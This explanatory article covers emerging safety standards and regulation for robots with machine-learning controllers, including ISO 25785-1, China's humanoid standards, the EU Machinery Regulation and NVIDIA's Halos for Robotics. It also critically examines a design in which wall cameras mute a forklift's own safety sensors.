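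ISO is developing a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. It covers robots with legs or wheels that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review, so several stages remained before publication. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover the demonstration in China where a humanoid kicked a child. A separate Part 2 is planned for installing these robots in a particular workplace.

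China has moved faster. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that the country's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. Robots must update the measurements of their own joints and posture at least 200 times a second and recompute their whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds.

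### What European law will require

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Several of its requirements match the plan. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must record data on its safety-related decisions, the manufacturer must keep that data for a year, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command. Objects the machine holds must also not fall, but no number of successful lifts can prove that they never will. The regulation allows for such cases by requiring manufacturers only to come as close to the objective as the state of the art permits.

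The choice of safety controller has legal consequences. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess six categories of product, including safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that this category includes most trained models, even if they stop learning before release. Intertek would gain business from this broad reading, but a cautious manufacturer would plan for it. Under that reading, a trained model that detects people and triggers the brakes would need an outside assessment. A conventional scanner with a simple program would not be in this category, although the rest of the regulation would still apply.

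The EU changed the rules again in 2026. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a law in force since 27 July takes machinery out of the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that manufacturers will temporarily have no AI-specific rules for safety functions. Manufacturers will largely lack detailed rules on training data or quality management. But they would have lacked them until then anyway, because the EU also postponed the AI Act's own requirements for AI in regulated products to the same date. Removing machinery adds a further gap only if the Commission is late or writes weaker rules.

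### Nvidia's Halos for Robotics

Companies can also buy parts of such a safety system. In June 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, which combines computers, software and an inspection service. NVIDIA says the computer contains a separate safety processor with its own power supply and clock. This separation fits the Simplex idea. NVIDIA also calls the part "SIL 3 capable", but that label only describes what the part is suitable for. A robot that contains it could still use the wrong stopping distance.

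One Halos design adds cameras to warehouse walls. In NVIDIA's example, a driverless forklift slows to a crawl inside a trailer because its own sensors misclassify the walls and cargo as obstacles. When the wall cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the system mutes the forklift's own safety functions. It switches them back on when a worker enters, or when a monitor detects a failed light or steam covering a lens.

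NVIDIA, the vendor, concludes that safety and productivity are "no longer in tension", but its description doesn't give the rate at which the cameras miss people. Suppose they miss one worker in 10,000 and the forklift's own sensors miss one in 1,000. If both are active and fail independently, one worker in 10 million would go unnoticed, but muting the forklift's sensors would raise that to one in 10,000. The monitor can detect a dark or blurred image, but it may not react when the AI overlooks a worker in a clear one. NVIDIA says the certification company TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept for this use, which is an earlier step than certifying a finished forklift.

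Customers can have NVIDIA's own laboratory inspect their designs before they go to an outside certification company. Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*, reports that Agility Robotics was the first to build Halos into its robots. Reusing already assessed parts should save work, but the customer still has to show that the brakes, floors and workers in its own warehouse match the assumptions behind that assessment.

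### Are these frameworks the right ones?

Hsu (2026) objects in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* that existing robot safety frameworks were made for deterministic systems in controlled environments. This is a fair criticism of attempts to certify the motion model itself, since nobody can specify its correct output for every camera image. It applies much less to the Simplex design, where the unpredictable part does not have final control over speed and distance. NVIDIA also writes that traditional safety methods no longer work in unstructured spaces, yet it bases Halos on IEC 61508 and ISO 13849. The objection is strongest for harm that depends on meaning, such as the blocked exit, where neither the old standards nor the new filters offer much assurance.

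Industry groups worry about delay. They warned in their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) that companies and authorities might interpret the Machinery Regulation's new requirements differently, but unclear rules are a reason to publish better guidance and examples. Safety limits also slow robots down. A 60-metre trip takes the warehouse robot 40 seconds at full speed and two minutes at 0.5 metres per second. If the robot is too slow to be useful, people will keep lifting 20 kg boxes by hand, which injures backs. Standards can also save time, however. E Lei, head of standards at the Beijing humanoid robot centre that led the drafting of China's standard for humanoid motion, told Beijing Daily that common interfaces let suppliers make parts without studying each robot separately.

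A robot can comply with the standards and still be unsafe. China's standards require a humanoid to grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time, so a robot that drops every tenth box could still meet that requirement. E Lei describes the figures as minimums. Regulators had also approved the 737 MAX before both crashes. A certificate is useful evidence that someone checked for known hazards using known methods, but the company still has to measure how its robots brake on its own floor and take them out of service when the results no longer match the plan.
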